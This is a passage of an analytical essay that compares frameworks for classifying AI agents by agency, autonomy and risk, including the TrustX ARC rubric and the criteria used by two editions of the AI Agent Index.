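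Differences in purpose probably explain part of why the schemes differ, but when purposes are described this finely, every scheme has its own, and no difference between schemes could count against the explanation. The explanation also makes the white paper's choice of dimensions look more deliberate than it needed to be. Shavit and colleagues think many or all of their seven practices apply under other definitions, so they could have added generality without changing any of the practices. A purpose constrains the dimensions only when some decision depends on the scores, and almost no decision in the white paper does.

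Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harm, and Dung wanted an account of agency that also covers bacteria and people, but their dimensions are mostly the same. Both score goal-directedness, planning and acting on the world without human help. If they had worked independently, this overlap would be strong evidence that purpose doesn't explain why the schemes differ. But Dung started from the earlier list, so the overlap mainly shows that a list written for one purpose can be reused for another. Dung's biggest addition, acting for reasons, does reflect the new aim, since philosophers care about it and its bearing on harm is unclear.

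*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, another scheme for regulators, proposes limits on agency in particular domains, insurance priced by agency, and a ceiling to prevent risks to society as a whole. It uses a different set of dimensions, namely independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity, and has no separate dimension for generality or the size of an agent's effects. This is probably because the paper proposes to measure and control agency through representation engineering, which means reading and altering patterns in a model's internal activity. An insurer would want to know both how firmly a model holds to a goal and what its user has connected it to, but only the first might show up in those patterns.

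### The thing scored

An assessor can score a model's potential, a system with its tools, or one use of that system. This choice should affect which dimensions the assessor uses, since it makes little sense to ask how directly a model affects the world before anyone has connected it to anything. Morris and colleagues' scheme fits this expectation well because it separates autonomy, which depends on use, from its two measures of potential.

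However, Aguirre has nearly the same three properties even though it scores something different, rating autonomy by what someone could easily make a system do. Schemes that score the same thing can also differ. Shavit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel disagree over generality, although both score systems with their tools and expect added tools to change the result.

The choice of what to score is a better explanation of why similar dimensions give different *scores*. For example, requiring approval for every action lowers Claude Code's autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but not on Aguirre's test. Even one scale can give a wide range if the assessor scores a whole product. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues rate Claude Code from L1 to L4 on the scale of user roles, because it resembles a simple chatbot while planning but can take many steps without approval in another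 mode. They also note that a chat product can go from L1 in ordinary conversation to between L3 and L5 during "deep research".

### The field drawn on

A scheme's academic background is often easy to recognise. Chan and colleagues took three of their four characteristics from economics, Dung took acting for reasons from philosophy, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang drew on human-computer interaction for a scale named after the user's role. These researchers seem unlikely to have arrived at one another's lists.

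Both papers discuss research that their dimensions don't reflect. Chan and colleagues summarise work in cognitive science on which agents can memorise, control themselves and communicate, but include none of these abilities among their characteristics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the law of agency a valuable framework and mention its rules on an agent's scope of authority, loyalty and right to delegate to subagents, but they took their dimensions from computer science and the debate over AGI. Scope of authority would make a good dimension, since an assistant that may spend $50 differs from one that may use the company credit card.

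The same book can also lead to different dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took an argument for including autonomy from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Chan and colleagues also drew on the textbook, but not for such an argument. A field seems to supply candidate dimensions, but authors still have to choose among them.

### A risk framework drawn from compliance standards

A fairer test of the field's influence would compare two schemes with a similar purpose and different sources. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, comes close. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, it is meant to match controls to risk, and its users should reassess an agent whenever its tools or deployment change. But Liu, Saxena and Asthana built its main rubric from existing governance frameworks,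 not from definitions of an agent. Their sources include the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, security guidance from the organisations OWASP and MITRE, and US Federal Reserve guidance on models used in banking. The result has twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3:

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
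| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Can only read or advise | Has full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | Could harm one user or a small group | Could harm the whole enterprise or the public |
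| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible actions | Irreversible or cascading actions |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Data can leave through several tools or external routes |

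Autonomy is the only dimension name this list shares with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Action authority, blast radius and reversibility cover parts of their efficacy dimension, but nothing in this list corresponds to their goal complexity or generality. None of the eight schemes compared earlier has a counterpart to this list's three dimensions about data. People who start from security and compliance rules will naturally ask where data goes, so the field a scheme comes from does seem to affect its dimensions here.

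Liu, Saxena and Asthana also include a checklist for whether a system is an agent, based on work by Bommarito and colleagues. It covers goals, perception, action, repeated perception and action, adaptation, and a stopping condition. They cite Chan and colleagues as showing that harms become more likely and more severe as agency increases, yet the checklist doesn't affect an agent's risk tier. The user roles from Feng, McDonald and Zhang do affect the tier, so autonomy counts both through those roles and as one of the twelve dimensions.

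An agent goes into the High tier if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise it is Medium if any dimension scores 2, and Low if every dimension scores 1. The rules also use an average score with a threshold of 1.5, which can't change the tier, although Liu, Saxena and Asthana say it helps to separate Medium from Low. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which is already enough for Medium or High.

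Using the highest score avoids the problem with adding ordinal levels, but it treats a 3 on one dimension as equal in seriousness to a 3 on any other. It also separates agents poorly, rating four of the seven example agents High, three Medium and none Low.

One of the High examples is a decision-support tool that leaves every final decision to a person. It scores 1 on autonomy and action authority, so most of the other schemes would rate it as barely agentic. But it handles regulated data such as medical records, so the High rating is reasonable as a measure of risk, though not of agenticness.

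Another example, the transaction agent, contradicts the rubric. It makes purchases and payments but gets 1 for action authority, the score for systems that can only read or advise. If it has full authority to execute transactions, it should get 3, which would move it from Medium to High. Liu, Saxena and Asthana acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and this mistake suggests that detailed descriptions of each score are not enough to prevent errors.

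### How the AI Agent Index changed its criteria

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) needed a scheme only to decide which products to include. The edition published in February 2025 declined to define "agent" and used the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, with some reworded. Goal-directedness no longer required a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning meant making plans and carrying them out, so a climate model could no longer score on it through prediction alone.

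The characteristics had no levels, so Casper and colleagues required a system to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. This relative threshold is easier to apply than an abstract cutoff, but it doesn't settle whether a system meets it when the system is ahead of ChatGPT-4o on planning and behind it on underspecification.

Casper and colleagues also excluded systems that could not do a diverse range of tasks in an open-ended way, such as tools that only propose fixes to code. This is a test of generality, which is not one of the four characteristics. They used their discretion for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. The final index had 67 systems.

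A year later, Staufer and colleagues again declined to define "agent", but they replaced the criteria. A product now had to meet all four of these:

| Criterion | What the product had to do | Closest earlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do most tasks independently, with a person's input on critical decisions | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy |
| Goal complexity | Take a high-level task and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity; Chan and colleagues' long-term planning |
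| Environmental interaction | Have write access to a computer and choose its own tools | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy; Chan and colleagues' directness of impact |
| Generality | Handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality; Chan and colleagues' underspecification |

The product also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general-purpose tasks. Finally, it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

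Staufer and colleagues' list is essentially Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, with efficacy renamed. Staufer and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as well as Chan and colleagues, for all four criteria, and also cite Feng, McDonald and Zhang for autonomy. The citations make the sources seem to agree more than they do, because Chan and colleagues' characteristics don't include autonomy or generality.

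None of the three explanations accounts for this change very well. Both editions document agents for the same kinds of reader, both score products or systems, and five of the later edition's nine authors had worked on the earlier one. Staufer and colleagues say they revised the criteria because the field had grown and changed. They also wanted to cover fewer systems in more depth, and Casper and colleagues had suggested a higher threshold for agency as one way to do that. The levels Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published two months after the earlier edition probably mattered too, because someone compiling an index can use a level as a cutoff. Feng had also joined the project, which may explain the addition of the user roles.

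The mixture caused a problem with the autonomy criterion. Staufer and colleagues quote the definition of level A.3 and say it corresponds to L2, but a product that leaves half of each job to its user fits L2 and fails A.3, which requires the system to do most tasks alone. L3, where the agent consults the user, would have been a closer match.

The choice of criteria also makes the two editions of the index hard to compare. In the earlier edition, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use. The later edition excludes coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot, but keeps Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. The drop to 30 products therefore doesn't mean there were fewer agents in 2025 than in 2024, and a change in the share of coding agents would be just as hard to interpret.

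### One standard set or several?

Problems like these are the best argument for a single standard. If everyone used the same dimensions and levels, nobody would have to guess how the levels on different scales match, and findings could accumulate. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, make a similar case for public services. They point to a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, which found that most don't specify the system they studied and many draw conclusions that the system doesn't support. They then propose another scheme, a three-dimensional framework for agents that act between citizens and governments.

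The best reply is that a standard set of dimensions would not have fixed those papers, because they did not describe the system, and a profile is no substitute for saying which model, tools and permissions it had. SAE's driving levels are not much help as a precedent either, since 凤凰网 reports that applying them directly to general-purpose agents falls far short.

Those who prefer several schemes can point out that people have different decisions to make. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent read patient records needs to know about data sensitivity, and a researcher studying why agents fail at long tasks needs to know about memory. A single set that served both would be long, and with a long set one system rarely dominates another. If all eleven ideas from the earlier comparison were separate dimensions, then under the simplifying assumptions used at the start, one system would dominate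 the other in only 1 pair in 1,024. To rank the remaining pairs, the hospital and the researcher would have to weight the dimensions, and they would probably choose different weights.

The main objection to having several schemes is that companies can pick the one that makes them look best. A developer could score a careless, unsupervised shopping agent on OpenAI's four components, where carelessness lowers the score, and present the lower score as evidence of caution. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to use a particular scheme. Customers and journalists usually can't impose one, and they may not notice that two companies' scores come from different scales.

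On balance, the case for several sets of dimensions is stronger, but assessors can still get most of the benefits of a standard if they share a record of the facts behind their scores. Staufer and colleagues already collect 45 fields of information on each product, including its tools, its memory, which actions need approval and how a user can stop it. One assessor could use such a record to score directness of impact and another could use it to score persistence for ARC, and either could redo the scores if the criteria changed.

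The available information is not enough to apply every scheme. Independent execution, as OpenAI defines it, depends on how often an agent succeeds, but only 9 of the 30 products report results on capability benchmarks. Developers would also have to disclose more, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact.
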